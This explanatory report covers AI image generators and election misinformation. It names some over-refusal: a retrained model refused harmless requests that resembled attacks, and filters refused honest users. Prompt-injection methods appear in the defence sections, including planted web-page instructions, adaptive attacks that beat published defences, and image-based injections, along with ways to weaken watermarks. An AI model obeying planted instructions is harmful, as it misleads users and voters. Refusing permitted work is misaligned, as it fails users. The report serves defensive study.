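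Attackers can also learn from their failures, as Li and colleagues' program did when it used the result of one attempt to improve the next. OpenAI's fixed set of prompts doesn't test for this. A more demanding test would give skilled testers a fixed number of attempts, let them change their approach after each refusal, and report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries.

A provider can make a filter harder to get past by limiting retries. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64% in 20 attempts but only 14% in three. A strict limit would also affect honest users whose work keeps triggering the filter. A nurse making a leaflet about wound care might get three refusals in a row, because whatever caused the first is likely to cause the next two. The provider could send such a case to a human reviewer before restricting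 the account.

### Cartoons as a middle course

OpenAI's cartoon rule for scenes of election interference is an alternative to refusing a picture or making it as requested. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the rule aims to make viewers less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence, while still allowing illustration and social comment.

Tom's Guide dates the rule to May 2026, when OpenAI first published the page, but the rule appears on that page in an update dated 20 October. The later date fits the Brennan Center's results better, since its researchers got some realistic fakes from ChatGPT between February and August but cartoons in October.

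The main advantage of rewriting a prompt instead of refusing it is that a mistake harms the user less. If a filter wrongly flags a county office's request for a picture of ballot stuffing for a training course, the office still gets an illustration it can probably use. The provider can therefore rewrite requests that look only slightly suspicious, even when refusing them would be unreasonable.

An invented scale makes this more precise. Let refusing a harmless request cost 1 point and letting a harmful one through cost 99. Suppose a cartoon costs an honest user only 0.1 points and prevents 90% of the harm. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, a cartoon is better than a realistic picture when

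89.1 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

Drawing a cartoon is the best choice when p is between about 0.1% and 8%. Complying is better below that range, and refusing is better above it. If the provider could only refuse or comply, it would have to refuse every request with p above 1%, including many from people like the training officer.

The benefit depends on how much harm the cartoon prevents. The rule held when Tom's Guide's reporter asked again for a realistic version, but that is weak evidence that it would stop a determined user, who could also take the cartoon to another company's product.

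Changing an image's style also doesn't correct false text in it. A cartoon poster that gives the wrong closing time for a polling place could keep voters away as effectively as a realistic one. OpenAI's ban on election interference and on discouraging people from voting covers cartoons too, so the company still has to check the picture's message after changing the style.

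## How can a system keep outside content from giving it orders?

A content filter checks for forbidden pictures, so it can't catch a planted instruction to make a permitted one. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to add a green star to the corner of the librarian's infographic of polling hours, the output filter would pass the picture, even though she never asked for a star.

The system can't ignore web pages either, because it needs them to find the polling hours. Database programmers solved a similar problem by setting the structure of a query before adding a visitor's data, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that this method doesn't carry over directly, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data,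 as a database language does.

### Ranking instructions by source

One approach is to train the chat model to give some sources more authority than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns, such as search results.

The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of this ranking. For web searches, a second model inserted instructions into the results, and the chat model learned to answer as if the inserted text were absent. Its resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% in the main tests, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training. It also refused or ignored harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests resembled attacks.

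Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, define the ranking exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the highest. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is left; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each rank of instructions narrows the set of acceptable responses, and the model skips any instruction that would leave none. If the operator bans real brands, the model skips a web page's request for a betting company's logo. But a request for a green star conflicts with nothing the operator or the librarian wrote, so this rule, taken literally, would allow it.

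Wallace and colleagues avoided that problem by teaching their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. This rule is too strict if the librarian asks the chatbot to follow the county's style guide, which is a web page of instructions. The researchers listed this as something to refine.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small chat model, against another model that kept revising its attacks. The model's score for resisting OpenAI's own fixed set of injections rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00, but its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

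They also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise each attempt. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each answer. These tasks involved rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so the rates don't measure how often a planted web page would work. An attacking model trained against the finished version also became steadily more successful. Retraining made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

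A company that builds a poster service on somebody else's closed model can't add this training itself, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out. The software around the model can also undo the ranking by putting outside content back into the model's input at a higher rank, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes. Even a model that follows the ranking perfectly will then follow instructions in that content.

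Image generation leaves another gap, because the ranks exist only inside the chat model. A separate image generator receives a single prompt, with nothing to distinguish the librarian's layout from a stranger's addition.

### Marking retrieved text as data

Any company can mark outside text without retraining a model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts special symbols before and after the text. The second, "datamarking", replaces every space with an unusual character, which marks the text throughout. The third encodes the text in a form a capable model can decode. In each case, the operator explains the marking in its instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

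The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing a simple attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. Datamarking didn't hurt performance on any of the four benchmarks the researchers tried. Encoding cut the success rate to zero but made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary language tasks, while GPT-4 could process encoded text well.

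The test counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer. An otherwise correct infographic with an unrequested star would have counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues report the same trends with a looser measure that counted any visible influence.

An attacker who knows the marks can imitate them, so the researchers recommend choosing new ones at random for each request. If a mark has five characters, each chosen from 10 possibilities, an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. But the model still processes the meaning of the marked text, so it can follow a planted instruction that doesn't imitate the mark. The researchers compare marking to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so callers could make free calls by imitating the tones.

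### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead gave attackers a lot of computing power and let them adapt to each of 12 published defences. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
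| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting method they tested as special delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against using alone. Random marks and encoding might do better, but they would need their own test. Nasr and colleagues also set out to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, so their rates don't show how much effort an attacker with a fake voting page would need.

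Later results vary with the attacker and the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences for a small open model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as its strongest attacker and still concluded that prompt injection "is not solved".

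Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. According to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, injections against the company's chat model Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some targets were probably much harder than others.

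*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a chat model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This was an easy case for code, because the defender knew which secrets to look for. A program can't have a list of every unwanted thing that might appear in an infographic, but it can check whether a closing time is actually a time.

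### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and to limit the damage when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

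In the "plan-then-execute" design, the model lists its actions before it reads any outside content. For example, the plan might be one search followed by one call to the image generator. A web page found in the search can't add a third action, such as sending an email.

This defense protects an infographic less than an inbox. The plan already includes making a picture, so the attacker doesn't need to add an action and only has to change what the picture shows. In the researchers' example, an instruction planted in a calendar can't change who receives an email but can rewrite its contents.

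Willison's "dual LLM" design adds a second model. As Garby and colleagues describe it in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads the data and can only return values. Ordinary software can pass those values to their destination without showing them to the planner. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in such a system can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. If the plan includes a choice, such as adding a map if a polling place has moved, a wrong answer can also decide which option the system takes.

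CaMeL, a system built on this design, completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a related defence, Progent, in which a program checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. With a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to Progent succeeded slightly less often, 2.6% of the time, perhaps because disguising the instruction also made it less forceful. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from one weak model and one hand-written attack. The researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of defence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

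These benchmarks mostly measure unauthorised actions, such as sending money or a message. A permitted call to an image generator with the wrong contents is a different failure, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes misleading text from the system's scope.

### Tracking where each piece came from

A system can also label every piece of information with its source and use the labels to decide what the information may affect. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything made from several inputs is untrusted if any of them is.

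*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Before an important action, a program checks the labels against a written policy. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks got through in every design tested, including FIDES, so the labels alone were not enough.

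Narisetty and colleagues note that tests of this kind of defence have mostly used fixed attacks, and that nobody has put the main systems through a common adaptive test. The perfect AgentDojo score therefore doesn't show that FIDES would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

Image prompts are particularly hard to track because the chat model rewords its source material. Older tracking software follows a value as a program copies it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this fails when a language model paraphrases, summarises or translates the text. If a web page asks for a green star and the chat model writes "a small emerald accent in the corner", the request and the prompt share hardly any words.

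The cautious approach is to label everything the model writes after reading the page as untrusted. But the label then covers the whole image prompt, including the title the librarian chose, so it no longer helps her find the problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how labels become too restrictive in this way, and how hiding outside data from the planner avoids this. The planner writes "closing time 1" in the prompt, and ordinary software replaces those words with the time and records its source.

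Templates of this kind already exist for other purposes. *ImageSentinel* (2025) describes image generators that look up reference pictures and then fill in a fixed sentence with the caption used in the search and the user's prompt, each in its own slot. The slots organise the prompt but don't protect it, because the generator receives the completed sentence as a single text.

### An infographic with named fields

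These general designs can be combined to handle the librarian's request, as described below. No published study appears to have tested the combination on an image generator, so it is not a proven defence.

1. A planning model reads the librarian's request before any search. It writes the title and layout, and lists nine empty fields for the names, opening times and closing times of three polling places.
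2. A separate model reads the search results one page at a time. It has no tools, and can only fill in those fields or leave them empty.
3. Ordinary software checks that each time is a time and that each name has no more than 40 characters. It stores every value with the web address and the sentence that supplied it.
4. The software puts the values into the image prompt without showing them to the planning model.
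5. The librarian sees the final prompt and the sources, corrects any mistakes and approves the picture.

If the model reads each page separately, an attacker's page can't change how the model reads the town's website. The chance that planted content reaches the picture then depends on the kind of content.

| Planted content | What enters the image prompt | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a green star | Normally nothing, because no field accepts it | None needed |
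| A long instruction in place of a closing time | Nothing, because the software rejects it | None needed |
| A short instruction in place of a name | The instruction, if it fits in 40 characters | The librarian's check |
| A closing time of 9 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. | The false time | The librarian's check of the source |

The name field is the weakest because it accepts free text. Even a genuine name could cause trouble, since words drawn in a picture can affect the rest of the scene. For example, the generator might add a fox to a picture for a polling place called Fox Lane School. The service could avoid both problems by having the generator make only the background and ordinary software add the names and times afterwards.

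The librarian's approval counts only if the prompt doesn't change afterward. OpenAI and xAI show developers the rewritten prompt along with the finished image, which is too late for the librarian to approve it. The service would have to send the approved prompt directly to an image model that doesn't rewrite it again.

### False hours and uploaded pictures

The fields keep out foreign instructions, but they don't verify that a closing time is correct. If the town's website gives 8 p.m. and a stranger's page gives 9 p.m., the software can detect the disagreement and refer it to the librarian. It shouldn't accept the majority answer, because an attacker can publish three pages while the town has only one. A better rule would accept times only from the town's and county's websites, though it would fail if somebody had altered one of those.

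Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of these systems trust everything the user enters, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting. If the librarian copies a paragraph from a neighbour's email into her request, the planning model will treat any instruction in it as hers.

Uploaded pictures are harder to handle than web pages. The reading model can return a closing time from a web page and discard everything else. But if the librarian uploads last year's infographic and wants the same design, the generator needs the picture itself, and any printed instruction or faint logo is in the same pixels as the design.

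*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested image-based attacks on three models that answer questions about pictures. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tried telling the models to treat the picture as data, lowering the picture's quality, and extracting its text separately to remove suspicious instructions. No single defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models. These rates may not apply to image generators, which process pictures for a different purpose.

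Separation can still help if the user needs only part of the picture's content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the dual design to programs that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes the whole plan first, and then a quarantined vision model examines the screenshots. A similar model could reduce last year's infographic to a few fields, such as two colours and the number of columns. The new infographic would only roughly resemble the old one, but none of the fields could carry a hidden logo into it.

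### The cost in usefulness and delay

A fixed plan works for requests whose steps the system can list in advance. The librarian's request is one of these, because the steps are the same whatever the hours turn out to be. If she asked for an infographic about the most interesting thing on the town's website, the planner couldn't choose the subject or the fields without knowing what was on the site. The system would have to ask her to choose or let outside text influence the plan.

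Published tests show this loss on other tasks. In the Progent experiment, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. Costa and colleagues found a smaller loss. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES's extra steps lowered performance by 6.3%. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on changing tasks in which some outside instructions were helpful, as the county's style guide would be. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on older benchmarks performed poorly on these tasks.

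The extra work also takes time and money. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) estimates that inserting marks every eight characters roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text. This adds little to the total when the marked text is one email in a long prompt, but search results can make up most of the prompt. If the librarian's conversation took 1,000 tokens and five web pages took 10,000, marking the pages would raise the total from 11,000 to about 21,000.

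Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended system. The infographic design would need far fewer, with one call for the plan and one for each page. The system could read five pages at once, so the delay would depend mainly on the slowest page.

The time the librarian spends checking may be the hardest to reduce. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. She can check six listed times against the town's website in a minute or two, but an office that approves 200 infographics a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading them. The service could show the prompt and all the sources but highlight only values that are new, come from an unfamiliar website or conflict with another page. The office would then have fewer decisions to make and more reason to look carefully at a highlighted closing time of 9 p.m.

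## Do watermarks and labels help once an image has left the product?

The librarian approves her infographic of polling hours and posts it on the town's website, and neighbours share screenshots of it. The provider's filters have no effect on those copies. A mark in the picture may still show a neighbour, a journalist or a social network that an AI product made the image.

The two main kinds of mark providers use are a signed record stored in the file alongside the picture and an invisible watermark in the pixels.

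### A signed record in the file

Most signed records follow C2PA, an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a record as a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The software that makes the picture ties these statements to the file and signs them with a secret key. Anyone with checking software can then confirm which company signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

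A sample check in OpenAI's developer documentation shows a record containing the company's name, the image model and the time the image was generated, to the second.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. A checker can detect tampering with the record, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file, but other parts have no such protection. The paper also criticises C2PA's advocates for sometimes overstating what the technology does, since its designers never meant it to determine whether content is authentic.

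The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and many social networks discard the record when somebody uploads a picture. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), resizing a picture or changing its file format can also break the record. OpenAI had attached C2PA records to its images since 2024, and it added a watermark in May 2026 because of these weaknesses.

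### A watermark in the pixels

OpenAI chose SynthID, a watermark Google announced in 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neural network makes tiny changes to a picture and a second network looks for those changes later. The first network runs only after the image generator has finished, so the method works with any company's generator. By the time of the paper, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

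The version of the watermark that Google offers to partners can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That is about 17 characters of plain text, which is too little to describe the picture's history but enough for a code that links to a fuller record kept elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends this combination because the watermark could reconnect a screenshot with its lost record.

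Google keeps tighter control over who can check images for its SynthID watermark. With unlimited checks, a forger could keep altering a picture until the detector no longer found the mark. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public only in October 2026. According to Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*, users must log in and can make about ten checks a day. The website recognises watermarked material from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but not from Meta, which has its own watermark and detector.

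Someone who doesn't know which product made a picture may need several tools to check it for marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists the marks in sample files from many generators. The ChatGPT and Gemini images had both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The Grok image had only the C2PA record, and the image from Luma, a smaller company, had no AI information in its metadata.

### What survives a crop or an edit

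Gowal and colleagues tested their partner version on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, including colour shifts, added noise and loss of quality. They set the detector to flag about 0.1% of unwatermarked pictures. At that setting, it found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. The next best method found 90.62% and 83.37% in the same two tests.

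Google tested its own product and chose both the changes made to the images and how severe they could be. The test also provides little evidence of how well the mark withstands deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible and say they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Reuters tested Meta's watermark in July 2026 with 40 pictures from the company's Muse Image model. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to the agency's report on GDN Online. With so few pictures, the true miss rate could be from about 40% to 69%. Even 40% would be a high miss rate for such a common edit, and Meta says on its website that the tool works on cropped images.

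SynthID did better in a real case that month, when a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell circulated during rumours about his health. The watermark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One case doesn't show how often the watermark survives, and a fake that had lost its watermark would not have been reported in the same way.

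AI editing is harder for a watermark to survive than cropping, because an editing model may redraw the whole picture. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing any watermark against such edits and telling users plainly how it can fail.

| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Signed statements about origin, edits and AI use | A short code |
| Who can read it | Anyone with checking software | Anyone with access to a suitable detector |
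| After a screenshot | Lost | Often readable |
| After compression or resizing | Often lost | Nearly always readable in Google's tests |
| After AI editing | Depends on whether the editing tool preserves the record | Uncertain |

A detector can also report a watermark that isn't there. In its guide, Engadget expected SynthID Detector to produce no false positives because it looks for a specific mark. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found five apparently genuine photographs from politicians' accounts that the public detector classed as "made or edited with Google AI". One showed a Member of Parliament on a tram, and another an MP's guide dog. The people responsible for the pictures denied using AI, although Full Fact couldn't rule out a small automatic edit, such as brightening.

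Google changed the tool on 15 October to return "Unsure" for all five. Full Fact later found another likely false positive. A Google spokesperson said that people who check many pictures they have no reason to suspect will see more such errors. At the 0.1% false positive rate in Google's paper, a detector would wrongly flag about five of every 5,000 unwatermarked pictures. The public tool may use a different threshold, and Full Fact did not try to measure how often the error occurs.

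### What a mark proves

Suppose a planted web page has changed one poll closing time on the librarian's infographic from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. The product still attaches its signed record and watermark. A neighbour who checks the picture correctly learns which company's product made it, and perhaps when, but not that the closing time is wrong, and could still arrive after the polls have closed.

OpenAI's help page warns that its checker does not confirm that a picture is accurate or in the right context, and does not identify who made it or why. The mark would therefore look the same if a forger had typed in the false time to mislead voters. It could also make the librarian look responsible, because it connects the picture with an AI product she used rather than with the page that deceived her.

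The same problem affects the hidden logos that Sun and colleagues studied. A reputable company's editing model draws the logo, so if the company marks the model's output, the image with the logo will carry the company's own name.

A more detailed record could help with indirect injection. The poster service could add the web address behind each closing time to the signed statements, so a journalist could trace "9 p.m." to a stranger's page. The products are not known to do this. The signature would show only that the service had recorded that source, not that the source was right. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes more generally that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

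A watermark or label doesn't show that a picture is false. An infographic with the correct hours would have the same mark as the poisoned one, and a real photograph may have a mark because its owner used AI to remove a lamp post.

A missing mark does not show that a picture is genuine. The picture may come from a generator that adds no marks, or an upload may have removed them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can fake the visible sign of a record by pasting the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, so a careful viewer has to open the record itself.

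### Labels on social networks

Few people will upload a picture to a detector before they share it, so most depend on the social network to read the marks and show a label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested this by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, or about 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

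At that rate, a missing label means very little. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures in someone's feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 33 of those and none of the real ones. Of the 967 unlabelled pictures, 67 are AI-made, or about 7%, compared with 10% of the whole feed. If the platform labelled 95 of the 100, the share among unlabelled pictures would fall to about 0.6%, and a viewer could reasonably treat a missing label as some evidence that a picture is real.

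Platforms can find more AI pictures by using classifiers that judge a picture's appearance, as Pinterest does. But these classifiers can also label a person's own work as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, where people could appeal that mistake.

Indicator's audit counted labels but did not measure whether they changed what viewers believed. Thomas Massie's belief that a labelled AI video lost him votes is only weak evidence that labels fail.

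A plain "made with AI" label also might not help the librarian's neighbours. The correct infographic and the poisoned one would carry the same label, so viewers couldn't use it to tell them apart. If the label made people more suspicious, it could reduce their trust in the correct hours as much as in the false ones.

An experiment could test this by showing people one of the two infographics, with or without the label, and asking them when the polls close. A useful label would make people less likely to accept the false time without making them doubt the true one. A warning that the town's website gives a different time would probably work better than a statement about AI.

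### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

A neighbour might instead show the picture to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. The chatbot may call a watermark detector or judge the picture by its appearance and what it finds online. Both methods have produced wrong answers.

In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first reported that Google's AI had altered the picture, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made it.

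Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a clearer fault in July. When he uploaded a real photograph and then an AI-made one in the same chat, Gemini repeated the first result for the second picture. The same happened in the opposite order and with videos. Schenk suspected the chatbot was mixing up the detector's results, since it appeared to contact the detector each time. He advised starting a new chat for every file, which removes the earlier result from session memory. Google told him on 16 July it had fixed the problem, and his tests appeared to confirm this.

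Over five months, Full Fact (2026) used the companies' developer interfaces to ask ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about fake content and false claims, and recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-made picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. The two Gemini models still made this mistake after Full Fact had written about the picture, so publishing a correction did not reliably fix the chatbots' answers.

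Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, describing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. ChatGPT and three Gemini models mistook a video of a September 2025 march in London for one of a march in May 2026. The video was real, so even a perfect watermark detector would not have exposed the false caption.

Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so its 39 errors don't give an error rate or a way to rank the chatbots. Some of the models were also old, since Google already offered Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside the 2.5 versions. Models that developers access directly may also lack tools that the consumer apps have. The examples are still good evidence against relying on a chatbot's verdict alone.

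A chatbot may not recognise a picture it made. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images they created* reports that the news agency AFP found chatbots had identified fabricated pictures as authentic, including some they had created themselves. A model that judges by appearance has no memory of the pictures it has made for other users, so it needs a watermark or a stored record to identify one.

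### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, but the disclosure can be lighter for obvious satire and art.

The Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. It left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. Another law firm, Cobalt, says it gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, but gave newer ones no extension. Pictures in circulation before 2 August don't need marks, although the European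 Commission recommends adding them where possible.

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Commission has published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

A mark that software can read may be invisible to people. In an August 2026 test, chatbots were asked for fake posts in the style of news outlets, and only one provider put a visible label under its picture, Notebookcheck reported. Article 50 doesn't require social networks to show users the marks that generators add.

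The duty to disclose deepfakes falls on organisations and professionals, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A campaign consultant who publishes a realistic picture of the mayor taking an envelope of cash would have to disclose that it is artificial. Someone who makes the same picture for personal use may have no such duty under Article 50, but the company that provides the generator must still mark it. The librarian's infographic probably isn't a deepfake, since nobody would mistake a chart of polling hours for a photograph, so her office could publish the wrong closing time without a visible AI label.
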